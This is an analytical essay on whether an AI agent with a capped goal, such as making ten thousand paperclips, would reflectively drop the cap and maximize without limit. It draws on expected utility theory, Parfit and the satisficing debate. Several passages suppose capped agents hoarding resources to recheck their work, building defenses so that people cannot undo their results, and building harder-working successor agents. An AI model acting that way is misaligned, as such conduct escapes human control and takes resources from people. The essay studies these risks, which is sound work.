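# Whether unbounded maximization is any less arbitrary than a capped goal

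## Capped goals, uncapped goals and three meanings of "arbitrary"

An AI agent whose goal is to make ten thousand paperclips has a capped goal, because once it has made them, it gains nothing by making another. If its goal is instead to make as many paperclips as possible, another paperclip is always an improvement, so the goal is uncapped. It is unclear whether a cap would hold if the agent could examine its own goals. The agent might ask why it should stop at ten thousand, when the number could as easily have been nine thousand or a million. If it found no answer, it might remove the cap and go on making paperclips for as long as it could.

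Paperclips are a stock example in writing on AI risk, which *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) traces to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that people could lose control of a very capable AI even if its goal had nothing to do with harming them. Capping the number of paperclips seems an obvious fix, and at least one practical proposal depends on AI systems having some wants that people can satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider granting an AI's unintended wants when doing so takes few resources, because a needless refusal gives the AI a reason to work against them. This works only while the wants remain easy to satisfy. Making ten thousand paperclips costs very little, but an AI that wanted paperclips without limit could use any amount of steel.

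### Five goals over the same paperclips

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else (Bostrom's term is "final goal"). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difference in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: people drink orange juice because they like it, but they open the car door only to get to the shop that sells it. The agent in the example wants paperclips the way people want the juice, not for holding papers together.

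A utility function turns a goal into arithmetic. It gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows exactly what its actions will lead to, the standard theory ranks actions by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

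The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose that carrying the umbrella is worth 5, walking dry without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 8 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The decision therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as on their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision.

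Here are five goals an agent could have about n paperclips.

| Goal | Utility of n paperclips | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | n | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Capped | min(n, 10,000), the smaller of the two | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if n is at least 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact | 1 only if n is exactly 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
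| Levelling-off | n/(n + 10,000) | about 0.33 | 0.5 | about 0.99 |

The scale of the numbers has no meaning, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The 10,000 in the capped row doesn't represent more value than the 1 in the all-or-nothing row, and dividing every number in the capped row by 10,000 would leave the goal unchanged.

The English instruction "make ten thousand paperclips" fits the capped, all-or-nothing and exact goals about equally well, but they lead to different behavior. An agent with 9,999 paperclips gets nearly the full score under the capped goal and zero under the all-or-nothing goal. An agent with the exact goal and 10,001 paperclips would melt one down. From here on, "capped goal" means min(n, 10,000) unless stated otherwise. It is the cleanest comparison with the uncapped goal because the two give the same value to each paperclip up to the ten-thousandth and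 differ only after that.

The levelling-off goal is bounded but not capped, because its utility approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The ten-thousandth paperclip adds about a quarter as much utility as the first, and the millionth about a ten-thousandth as much. Every paperclip still adds something, so an agent with this goal and no other use for its steel would keep making them. The formula also contains the number ten thousand, but as the point where utility is halfway to its ceiling, not as a place to stop. The uncapped goal has no ceiling at all, which causes other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to that theory.

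The agents also differ in which gambles they accept. Suppose each can have either ten thousand paperclips for certain or a coin toss between thirty thousand and none. The uncapped agent takes the toss, because its expected utility is 15,000 against 10,000 for the certain option. The other four decline; for the levelling-off agent, the toss has an expected utility of 0.375 and the certain option 0.5. Now suppose the choice is between five thousand for certain and a toss between ten thousand and none. The uncapped and capped agents are indifferent, and the levelling-off agent prefers the certain five thousand. The all-or-nothing and exact agents gamble, because five thousand is worthless to them.

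All of this assumes an agent with one goal. Yudkowsky and Soares stress, in the supplement's page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, that an agent with one satiable want and one insatiable want is insatiable overall. A diver short of air will fight to reach the surface and then stop thinking about oxygen, but the same diver may never have enough money. Likewise, if an agent's utility is min(n, 10,000) plus the number of staples in the world, the utility it gets from paperclips is capped but its total utility is not.

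### What "arbitrary" can mean

People who call the figure of ten thousand arbitrary may have any of three complaints in mind.

One meaning of "arbitrary" is that nothing further justifies the goal, which makes the goal groundless. From the agent's point of view, every terminal goal is groundless, since an agent that could name a further purpose for its paperclips would be treating them as a means. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* uses "arbitrary" in this sense and applies it to an uncapped goal, making as many paperclips as possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi indefinitely, and one that maximizes paperclips across all the space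 and time it can affect. Only the sand-counting task has an end, but the thesis does not depend on whether a goal has one.

An agent need not be troubled that its goal has no deeper justification. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. If it found that it was bad at predicting the results of experiments, it would want to fix that, because poor predictions get in the way of almost any goal. But its desire for giant cheesecakes leads to giant cheesecakes, which by its own standards counts in the desire's favor. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a capped goal, such as making ten thousand paperclips.

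Another complaint is that the goal is adjustable, meaning that it contains a number that could have been different. If the agent's makers had ten thousand documents to clip, the documents would determine the number. But if the agent wants paperclips for their own sake, ten thousand is a free parameter, a number that the rest of the rule doesn't determine. Philosophers of distributive justice face a similar complaint. Sufficientarians hold that justice is centrally about everyone having enough, so they must say how much is enough, and critics ask why the threshold should be there. *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021) answers a "no-threshold" objection and an "arbitrariness" objection in separate sections. The same distinction is useful here, because doubting that a goal should have a cap at all is different from doubting where the cap is set.

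*Thresholds in Distributive Justice* distinguishes a threshold's level, what it measures, and how it treats benefits above and below it, and argues that this analysis helps answer the charge of arbitrariness. The capped goal's level is ten thousand, it measures paperclips, and it gives full credit below the line and none above. The all-or-nothing goal has the same level and measures the same thing, but its treatment is harsher, and someone could object to that treatment without objecting to the number. Deleting the number from "make ten thousand paperclips" removes the level, but the agent still has to decide what counts as a paperclip.

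The remaining complaint is that the goal is uneven, meaning that it treats like units differently. The capped agent values the ten-thousandth paperclip at one and the next at zero, even though the same machine made both from the same wire. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's famous example of uneven concern, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side and says only that such a man could still be highly intelligent.

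The capped agent is only partly like Parfit's man, who picks out particular pains by their date. If a million paperclips exist, the capped agent doesn't care which ten thousand it has. The value it places on another paperclip depends only on how many there are already. Oxygen works the same way for the diver, and few people would call the diver irrational. Whether this unevenness is a fault depends on whether the next unit must be worth as much as the last.

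Adjustability and unevenness always occur together among the five goals in the table, so they are easy to confuse, but other goals have only one of the two. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as there are people alive, and is indifferent to any beyond that. Its goal is uneven, but the population determines the cap, so nobody had to choose a figure. Now suppose another agent's utility is the number of paperclips plus twice the number of staples. Someone could have chosen three times instead of twice, but every paperclip counts the same as every other.

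The arbitrariness objection to capped goals is that nothing about paperclips favors ten thousand over any other number, so an agent that examines its goal will find no reason to stop there. Without that unexplained number, the goal is simply to make as many as possible.

The tu quoque ("you too") reply is that nothing about paperclips favors making as many as possible either. If lacking a justification is a reason to give up a goal, it counts against the maximizer's goal as much as the capped one, so it gives the agent no reason to switch from one to the other.

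The reply looks strong against the charge of groundlessness, because both goals are groundless, but it may not answer the other two charges. The uncapped goal appears to contain no number, and it values every paperclip alike. An objector can therefore admit that neither goal has a justification and still say that the capped one has an extra part that needs one. Some predictions that limits will not last don't appeal to justification at all. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that pushing on the world in some direction is a "simpler and more stable deep structure" for planning than pushing a little and then stopping. Showing that maximizing is unjustified would not answer that. However, their claim is mostly about how hard an agent tries, and an agent can try very hard to achieve a capped goal.

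### Capped wants and uncapped effort

Bostrom makes this point with an agent told to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps gathering resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, makes the same argument about an agent whose goal is only ten paperclips.

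Suppose the capped agent has counted its ten thousand paperclips and sees one chance in a thousand that it is a single paperclip short. Its expected utility is 9,999.999. A recount that halves the chance of a shortfall raises this to 9,999.9995, a gain of one two-thousandth of a paperclip. If the recount uses up nothing the agent cares about, even that gain is enough reason to do it. Making a hundred spares would also guard against a shortfall, so a capped agent may overshoot its own cap, wanting the surplus only as insurance. It may also defend what it has already achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only for one particular car to be red, and that still finds uses for more energy, such as making extra sure of the color and building defenses so that nobody can ever paint the car blue.

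Bostrom's argument works only if continuing to recount has no relevant downside. The agent might have other wants that compete for the same resources. Recounting on a vast scale might also damage the paperclips or alarm people into switching the agent off, and after enough recounts those dangers could outweigh the remaining chance of a miscount. A deadline matters too. If the goal is to have ten thousand paperclips at midnight tonight, nothing the agent does tomorrow can help. A satisficing agent, which accepts an option that is good enough, could stop once it was 95 percent sure, though Yudkowsky and Soares's *Can we just make it lazy?* warns that such an agent would have no objection to building a harder-working one.

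The agent still has a capped goal while it does all this checking. From outside, a capped agent filling warehouses with counting machines might look much like a maximizer, but you could tell them apart by offering each a million more paperclips for free. The maximizer would take them, while they would be worth nothing to a capped agent that was already as sure of its ten thousand as it could get.

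## The reply that "maximize X" is just as unjustified

Written out in steps, the objection to the cap looks like this:

1. An agent that reflects on its goal discards any part of the goal for which it finds no reason.
2. It finds no reason for 10,000 rather than 10,001.
3. So it discards the cap.

Both this argument and the reply to it are reconstructions. The published debates behind them are about human desires, or about whether a very intelligent AI would give up a goal like making paperclips altogether, rather than about a numerical limit on an AI's goal.

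The second step is about the choice of cap. A capped agent with ten thousand paperclips doesn't need a reason to stop, but it can't explain why its utility function is min(n, 10,000) and not min(n, 10,001).

The first step, the discard rule, has its best precedent in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit describes a man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, and his only reason would be that the longer ordeal is more than a year away. Another man cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home and very little about anyone farther off. Parfit calls both patterns irrational because each draws an arbitrary line. A cap at ten thousand paperclips also seems to draw an arbitrary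 line.

Parfit adds that the man really does care less about people more than a mile away, and isn't just using the mile as a policy to limit how much he gives to charity. The same distinction applies to paperclips. An agent that stopped at ten thousand to save steel would have a reason to stop somewhere, and any figure of about that size would do. In the discussion under *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post on these cases, the blogger argues that an ad hoc choice of means can be perfectly rational, but an arbitrary choice of ultimate ends never is. This is close to the discard rule, though it is a claim about what is rational, not a prediction of what an intelligent agent would do.

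### Applying the rule to the rest of the goal

Suppose the agent follows the discard rule, drops the figure of ten thousand and sets out to make as many paperclips as possible. If it keeps reflecting, it can ask why it wants as many as possible rather than as few as possible, and nothing about paperclips answers that question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper that argues against building powerful AI agents, makes a similar point about goals in general. It says that an agent has a goal when it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and that this requires an arbitrary choice between the goal and its negation. The discard rule would therefore require the agent to drop "as many as possible" too.

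The discard rule next removes "paperclips", since the agent has no reason to want them instead of staples. The agent then has no goal and no reason to make anything. The objector wanted an argument that would turn a modest paperclip maker into an unlimited one, but applying the rule evenly removes both agents' goals.

Any other terminal goal would be just as unjustified, since a goal with a further purpose isn't terminal. Hubin (1991) makes this point in *Irrational Desires* about Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If the man explained that Tuesdays were special, he would only show that his indifference came from a deeper desire.

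Hubin makes the closest published argument to the tu quoque reply. He defends a version of David Hume's view that basic desires have no reasons behind them and need none. He compares a woman who wants a saucer of mud, for no further purpose, with people who want to avoid pain. Human physiology explains why almost everyone wants to avoid pain and hardly anyone wants a saucer of mud, but it is a cause of these desires, not a reason for them. Hubin argues that people should be sure they can justify their own pattern of concern before they demand that the Tuesday man justify his.

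The objector might instead appeal to a standard outside the goal. Hubin answers that a thing is arbitrary only relative to some standard. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be morally arbitrary, but it isn't prudentially arbitrary. For any consistent set of desires, someone could construct one standard that endorses it and another that doesn't. So anyone who calls ten thousand arbitrary has to say by what standard, and why reason requires the agent to accept that standard.

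Some philosophers think reflection can show that one goal is better than another. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why an AI that can work out that it won't win at Go if someone turns it off couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning. If they are right, there are reasons for some goals, and the discard rule wouldn't discard those. But maximizing paperclips is one of their examples of a goal that a person could revise on reflection. By a standard of real worth, ten thousand paperclips might be worthless, but it is hard to see why a galaxy of them would be any better. Müller and Cannon also complain that people who assume any goal is as good as any other seldom state or defend that assumption. The tu quoque reply doesn't depend on an assumption that strong, because it compares only two goals, both about paperclips.

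The mathematician Olle Häggström disputes Müller and Cannon's argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He points out that an AI considering whether to change its goal needs some criterion for comparing goals, and until it changes, that criterion is its current goal. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to ecosystem preservation would therefore ask which choice leads to more paperclips. By the same reasoning, a capped agent considering a switch to the uncapped goal would ask which choice makes it more certain of its ten thousand paperclips.

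The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the maximizer couldn't appeal to some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström replied that an AI that did so was never a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Similarly, an agent that follows the discard rule wants to make ten thousand paperclips unless that number turns out to lack a reason, and it has no reason for that condition either.

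### Discarding only what the rest of the goal leaves unexplained

The objector could propose a weaker rule, under which the agent takes wanting paperclips as given and discards only the parts of its goal that the rest of the goal doesn't explain. Wanting paperclips doesn't explain wanting ten thousand of them, so the agent would drop the number but still want paperclips.

This version does pick out a real difference between goals. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Indy, an imaginary man whom the philosopher Sharon Street invented to make indifference to Tuesdays look less irrational. Indy's psychology changes in a regular cycle, so that he feels detached from pain every Tuesday. His other desires explain his indifference, because he wants to avoid suffering and on Tuesdays pain doesn't make him suffer. The post suggests testing this by offering Indy a choice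 between intense suffering on a Tuesday, from a machine that prevents his usual detachment, and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such.

A similar check shows whether something else the agent wants explains its cap. If an agent wants one paperclip for each of its ten thousand documents, its cap will rise to 10,001 when it gets another document. But if it wants ten thousand paperclips for their own sake, nothing else in its goal will change the number, so the objector is right that the number is unexplained in this sense.

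To get from there to the uncapped goal, however, the objector has to assume that the capped goal combines a wish for paperclips with a separate limit on that wish. It might instead be a single wish for ten thousand paperclips, just as someone who wants to write a sonnet wants a whole poem of that form rather than lines of verse with an unexplained limit of fourteen. Even if the goal does have two parts, they could be a wish for ten thousand of something and a choice of paperclips as the thing. The unexplained part would then be the paperclips rather than the number.

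The objector also has to assume that wanting paperclips explains wanting as many as possible. Otherwise "as many as possible" is unexplained too, and the softened rule removes it along with the number. But wanting something often doesn't involve wanting as much of it as possible. People who want a child rarely want as many children as possible, and we don't assume they are suppressing a larger wish.

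### Preferring the goal with fewer unexplained parts

Another way to repair the argument is to admit that every goal has unexplained parts and say that the agent will prefer the goal with the fewest. The uncapped goal has two, wanting paperclips and preferring more of them. The capped goal has both of these plus a number. This count is fair only if a goal without a number is simpler, but suppose it is.

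The agent still needs some reason to care about the count. Bostrom mentions that an agent has a practical reason to discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. This reason hardly applies to the cap, because ten thousand fits into fourteen bits, and the cap is almost certain to make a difference to an agent that can easily make ten thousand paperclips.

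A more philosophical reason would be that rational agents try to make their desires general and unified. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, revisits a test he proposed thirty years earlier, under which a desire is open to criticism if it isn't suitably general or doesn't belong to a coherent and unified set. Hills (2008), in the prize-winning student essay *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that rationality demands so much. Someone who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas may come to like all dogs, but it isn't irrational to dislike Scottish terriers. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that likes its first ten thousand paperclips and is indifferent to the rest.

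Smith still thinks that some desires face pressure to become more general and unified, but he says that desires can be both and still be arbitrary. One of his examples involves an uncapped goal, in which everyone wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their desires would be perfectly unified, but it would still be arbitrary that they had them, because they could all have wanted something else. Smith once hoped to remove this arbitrariness by showing that all ideal reasoners, in any possible world, would end up with the same basic desires, but he now thinks that attempt failed. If maximizing pleasure can be arbitrary in this way, maximizing paperclips can be too.

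A preference for fewer unexplained parts also has no obvious stopping point. A reader of *Examples of irrational desires* objected that if caring about every day is more coherent than leaving out Tuesdays, then it must be more coherent still to care about every person, then every organism, then every emotion and not just happiness. This chain ends with an agent that ranks all outcomes equally and so has no preferences. The blogger replied that some distinctions, such as the one between happiness and misery, really do matter, and others don't. That may be a good answer in ethics, but it doesn't help here. Nobody claims that the difference between paperclips and staples matters in that way, so an agent that keeps removing unexplained parts will remove the paperclips too.

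### What is left when the number goes

But if the agent does delete only the number, "make ten thousand paperclips" becomes "make paperclips", which could still mean several things.

| What the agent might now want | Utility of n paperclips | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0, whatever n is | Has no reason to make any |
| At least one paperclip | min(n, 1) | Makes one |
| Some paperclips | Depends on what counts as "some" | Makes a few |
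| As many as possible | n | Keeps going |

Deleting 10,000 from min(n, 10,000) leaves a formula that needs another value. Using 0 gives the first row, and using 1 gives the second. To get the last row, the agent has to raise the value without limit, but the objection gives it no more reason to change 10,000 to 10,001 than to 9,999. Asking why the agent should stop at 10,000 is no better an argument for a higher cap than asking why it should go that far is for a lower one.

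An agent can want there to be paperclips without counting them, just as someone can hope there is life on other planets without setting a threshold of one organism. This is a reply to an objector who might say that "at least one" contains a number too.

Parfit leaves the same choice open in his own cases. He objects to the line at one mile, but he doesn't conclude that the man must care about everyone equally. He thinks it is not irrational to care equally about everyone, or to care more about one's own community. Even caring about nobody else may not be irrational, though he calls it deplorable. He also thinks that caring gradually less about pain the further off it is, as people commonly do, is less open to criticism than a sudden drop after one year. The levelling-off goal, n/(n + 10,000), is gradual in a similar way, since each paperclip adds a little less than the one before. So an agent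 that accepted everything Parfit says about arbitrary lines could replace its cap with a levelling-off goal, or stop caring about paperclips altogether.

To rule out these alternatives, the objector needs an argument that "more is always better" is the default, the view an agent falls back on when it has no guidance on how much to want. Parfit doesn't supply one. He persuaded the philosopher Robert Adams that ultimate aims can be irrational, but Adams (1989) remarks in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* that Parfit gives less help in finding a general criterion for which ones are. An objector could try to base a criterion on the fact that each paperclip is like the next, or that a goal with no number in it is simple. The tu quoque reply doesn't answer either argument, because neither depends on the cap being unjustified.

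Showing that "maximize X" is also unjustified does not justify the cap. If the two goals are equally unjustified, neither a capped agent nor a maximizer has a reason to switch to the other's goal, and a developer deciding which goal to give an AI would have to choose on other grounds, such as how much steel each would use. The reply also concerns only what an agent has reason to do, so it does not rule out an agent losing its cap through a fault in its training or a mistake while rewriting its own code.

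## Whether the next unit must be worth as much as the last

An objector who gives up on calling the cap unjustified can still complain that it is uneven. This argument takes the wish for paperclips as given and asks the agent only to be consistent. In steps:

1. The agent values its ten-thousandth paperclip for being a paperclip.
2. The next one is a paperclip in exactly the same way.
3. An agent that values a thing for certain features must place the same value on anything else that has them.
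4. So the agent must value the next paperclip as much as the last.

The argument doesn't depend on the figure of ten thousand, so it applies again at every higher count and leads to an agent whose utility is n. This conclusion is stronger than "more is better", because it rules out even the levelling-off goal, in which each unit adds slightly less than the last.

Step 3 has wide appeal. *Examples of irrational desires* relies on something like it to criticize Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, because his preference "fails to treat like cases alike".

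In one sense, the capped agent treats all paperclips alike, because its utility depends only on how many it has, not on which ones. The ten-thousandth paperclip is whichever one was made last, and it would have been a different one if the machine had made them in another order. If U(n) is the utility of n paperclips, the next one adds U(n + 1) − U(n), and that amount can change as n grows even though the agent treats the paperclips alike.

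To keep that difference constant, the objector must also assume that each paperclip has a value that doesn't depend on what else exists, and that the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its members. Such a utility function is called additive. Step 3 already assumes additivity, because it assigns a value to a single paperclip, while the agent's utility function assigns values only to totals.

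The weaker premise that an extra paperclip is always worth something, however little, would be enough to rule out a cap. The levelling-off goal satisfies that premise without being additive. The capped agent accepts neither the weaker premise nor additivity, so the objector has to give it a reason to accept at least one of them.

### Chairs, oxygen and lives

A host with ten guests wants ten chairs. An eleventh, identical chair is no use to her tonight, and it isn't inconsistent of her to value it less than the others. Similarly, a diver needs only so much oxygen, and too rich a supply can be poisonous.

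The objector can fairly reply to both cases that chairs and oxygen are means. The host values a chair because it gives a guest somewhere to sit, which the eleventh chair doesn't do. But an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no further purpose that ten thousand of them could fulfil.

The objector's best case is saving lives. Suppose a rescuer brings ten people out of a burning building, decides that ten is enough, and goes home, leaving behind an eleventh who would have been just as easy to save. Almost everyone would think this appalling. In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) discusses a fire so dangerous that nobody has a duty to go in. Even then, he says, it can't be permissible to save two people rather than three because the rescuer doesn't much like the third.

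Saving an eleventh life does seem to be worth as much as saving the tenth, as the objection requires, because the eleventh person loses as much by dying as the tenth would have lost, whatever happens to the other ten. A paperclip loses nothing by not existing, so the example of lives doesn't show that each further paperclip must be worth as much as the last.

When people want something for its own sake, having more of it isn't always better. A stamp collector may want one copy of every stamp in a series. A second copy of the same stamp would have filled the gap just as well if it had arrived first, but it adds nothing to the set. Parfit mentions a whim he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, wanting there to be parsley on the moon, and calls it excellent. Someone with this whim could be fully satisfied by a single sprig, even though a second would have every feature of the first.

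The collector wants a complete set, and the person with the whim wants some parsley on the moon. Each item matters because it helps achieve that result, and once the result is achieved, more of the same items add nothing. Wanting ten thousand paperclips to exist has the same structure, and the size of the number makes the wish stranger but no less consistent.

### Parfit's arbitrary lines

Parfit's account of why his own cases are arbitrary seems to apply to the cap as well. The men in those cases care less about suffering on Tuesdays, in later years or among distant strangers because of when or where it happens, though the suffering itself is no different. Parfit calls such a property purely positional and says that it draws an arbitrary line. The ten-thousand-and-first paperclip also differs from the one before only in its position in a count.

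However, Parfit's principle is about people who discriminate between equally bad pains or equally good pleasures. His man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt as much as the same operation on Wednesday, and he cares about the pain in the normal way once Tuesday comes. The principle therefore assumes that the things being compared are equal in value, but the objector has yet to show that the next paperclip is as good as the last.

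The Tuesday man's concern is also additive, because his indifference to a painful Tuesday doesn't depend on how much pain he suffers during the rest of the week. He in effect adds up his future pains, counting those on Tuesdays as zero and all others in full. The man with the one-mile limit does the same with other people's suffering, giving a low weight to anyone beyond the line. Both men weight similar units differently. The capped agent weights all paperclips equally but doesn't add them up, because the value of each one depends on how many it has. If a thief takes one of its first ten thousand, a spare immediately becomes as valuable as the missing one was, whereas nothing that happens on Wednesday makes the Tuesday man start caring about next Tuesday.

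So the charge of treating like cases differently applies to Parfit's men but not to the capped agent. The objector could still say that the agent ought to add up paperclips, but Parfit's cases don't show that, because the men in them already add things up.

Sharon Street responded to the example of the Tuesday man by describing Indy, who feels detached from pain on Tuesdays. A capped agent could have a similar psychology. It might enjoy making each of its first ten thousand paperclips and feel nothing about any after that, as people lose interest in food when they are full. This would make the cap easier to understand, but only because the agent would now want paperclips for the enjoyment they bring. Street's approach therefore defends a limited appetite for paperclips better than it defends a cap on wanting them for their own sake.

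### The dispute over satisficing

Philosophers usually discuss stopping short of the maximum under the heading of satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, explains that Simon wanted a rule that people could follow. Maximizing expected utility requires a utility and a probability for every possible outcome. Simon's agent rates each outcome only as satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0), then picks any action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. People can also use these ratings to decide when to stop searching, for example by buying the first wine they find that is good enough for dinner.

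Simon's two ratings resemble the two utilities of the all-or-nothing goal, but his rule for choosing differs from maximizing expected utility because it ignores probabilities. Someone who accepts that people should maximize can still recommend Simon's rule, because the time it saves can be used for other things.

The philosopher Michael Slote went further in the 1980s, arguing that a person can rationally turn down something better even when taking it has no downside. Suppose you have had a good lunch and aren't hungry, and there is a free chocolate bar nearby that you would enjoy. Slote thinks you may leave it. He also thinks that someone selling a house may accept the first good offer, even if waiting a few days would safely bring a higher one.

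Slote's critics say the house example is convincing only because waiting is normally a nuisance and a risk. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, removes the wait. Two offers arrive together, for $200,000 and $210,000, and the seller prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so the seller can't justify taking the smaller one on that ground, and whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it. Philip Pettit made the same point against Slote in 1984, objecting that Slote's agent engages in unmotivated submaximization, taking less than the best when nothing counts in favor of taking less.

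Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* draws the same contrast with ice cream. If two tubs cost the same and are equally fattening, it is hard to see why anyone should take the worse one just because it is good enough. But if you have already bought the worse tub when the shop gets a delivery of the better one, you may reasonably keep yours, even if refunds are easy.

Patricia Greenspan's defense of satisficing also relies on already having something good. She describes being happily settled on the Italian Riviera when someone offers her a move to Rome. She grants that Rome would make her vacation even better, but thinks she may turn the offer down because what she has is good enough. *We Are Optimizers* reinterprets her choice with arithmetic. Suppose seven days remain, the journey takes one of them, a day in Rome is worth 12 units and a day on the Riviera 10, and the hassle of moving subtracts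 2. Going to Rome is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70. With slightly more hassle, staying would be better.

The figures are made up, so they show only that an optimizer might behave as Greenspan did, not that she was optimizing. She could insist that Rome would be better even after allowing for the journey, but her example would then be much closer to Schmidtz's two offers, where turning down the better one looks like a mistake.

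Tucker (2016) gives a more direct defense in *How to think about satisficing*. He thinks earlier defenders, including Slote, mostly justified giving up the best because of a competing consideration, such as a family tie or another person's rights. His satisficer has no such consideration. She aims at a good enough amount purely for its own sake, and takes it because it gives her what she really wants. His example is a choice between a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being and one with 9,000,001.

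Tucker agrees that the extra unit is a reason to choose the better life, but he denies that every such reason makes it wrong to choose otherwise. A reason can justify a choice without requiring it, just as a diner may have good reason to order either of two dishes. He suggests that below the point where a life goes well, a possible improvement both justifies and, if nothing opposes it, requires taking it, while above that point it only justifies taking it. Critics say they can't imagine a reason that justifies without requiring, and Tucker replies that this isn't an argument. He claims only to have shown that the standard objections to satisficing fail, not that satisficing is appropriate, and he describes the result as a kind of stalemate.

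### What the capped agent turns down

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the agent ranks the larger option higher. Schmidtz's seller prefers $210,000, and Tucker's satisficer knows that the extra unit makes life better. The capped agent has no such ranking. Suppose three agents can choose between 10,000 and 12,000 paperclips, without giving anything up for either.

| Agent | Ranks 12,000 above 10,000? | Can take 10,000 by its own standards? |
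|---|---|---|
| Maximizer with an uncapped goal | Yes | No |
| Satisficer with an uncapped goal that treats 10,000 as good enough | Yes | Yes |
| Maximizer with a capped goal | No | Yes |

Unlike the satisficer, the capped agent doesn't pass up something it ranks higher, so it can take 10,000 without rejecting the usual theory that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. Schmidtz draws a similar line between moderation, which concerns how much someone wants, and satisficing, which concerns how they pursue it. A person determined to be a millionaire by thirty who stops as soon as she has a million is a satisficer with immoderate wants. Someone else may have modest wants and still do everything possible to satisfy them. In Schmidtz's terms, the capped agent is both moderate and an optimizer.

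Pettit's charge of submaximizing doesn't apply to this agent, because the agent has no better option to pass up. Tucker also discusses the objection that a satisficer frustrates its own ends, but that doesn't apply either. As he points out, someone whose ultimate aim is at least 9 million units of well-being can coherently choose 9 million.

Another objection still partly holds. Consequentialist moral theories judge actions by their results. Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every satisficing version of these theories lets people bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Weber similarly rejects Slote's threshold because it allows someone to forgo a better outcome that would have been no more burdensome.

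A capped agent with 12,000 paperclips could melt down 2,000 of them without losing any utility. It ranks the two outcomes equally, so Bradley hasn't found a mistake in its reasoning. But suppose a rescue robot's utility is the number of people it saves, up to ten. It could leave an eleventh person in a fire without violating its own ranking either, and that would be monstrous. Bradley's objection shows a fault in the robot's goal. It shows a fault in a cap on paperclips only if the extra paperclips are good for someone.

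Schmidtz also asks what makes a moderate preference rational. Slote describes a woman who wants to be as fine a lawyer as her mother, but not the best lawyer she could be. Schmidtz suggests several explanations, including that modest career goals leave time for her children and that she has a clearer idea of how to match her mother than of how to become the best. An agent that wants only paperclips has no children or health to leave time for, so it lacks that kind of explanation and its cap remains unexplained. This is the earlier complaint about a free parameter, and it doesn't show that the next paperclip must be worth as much as the last.

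The literature on satisficing also can't show that the next unit must be worth as much as the last. It is about whether someone who ranks more above less must choose accordingly, and a capped agent doesn't rank more above less once it reaches its cap.

### Which values suit a threshold

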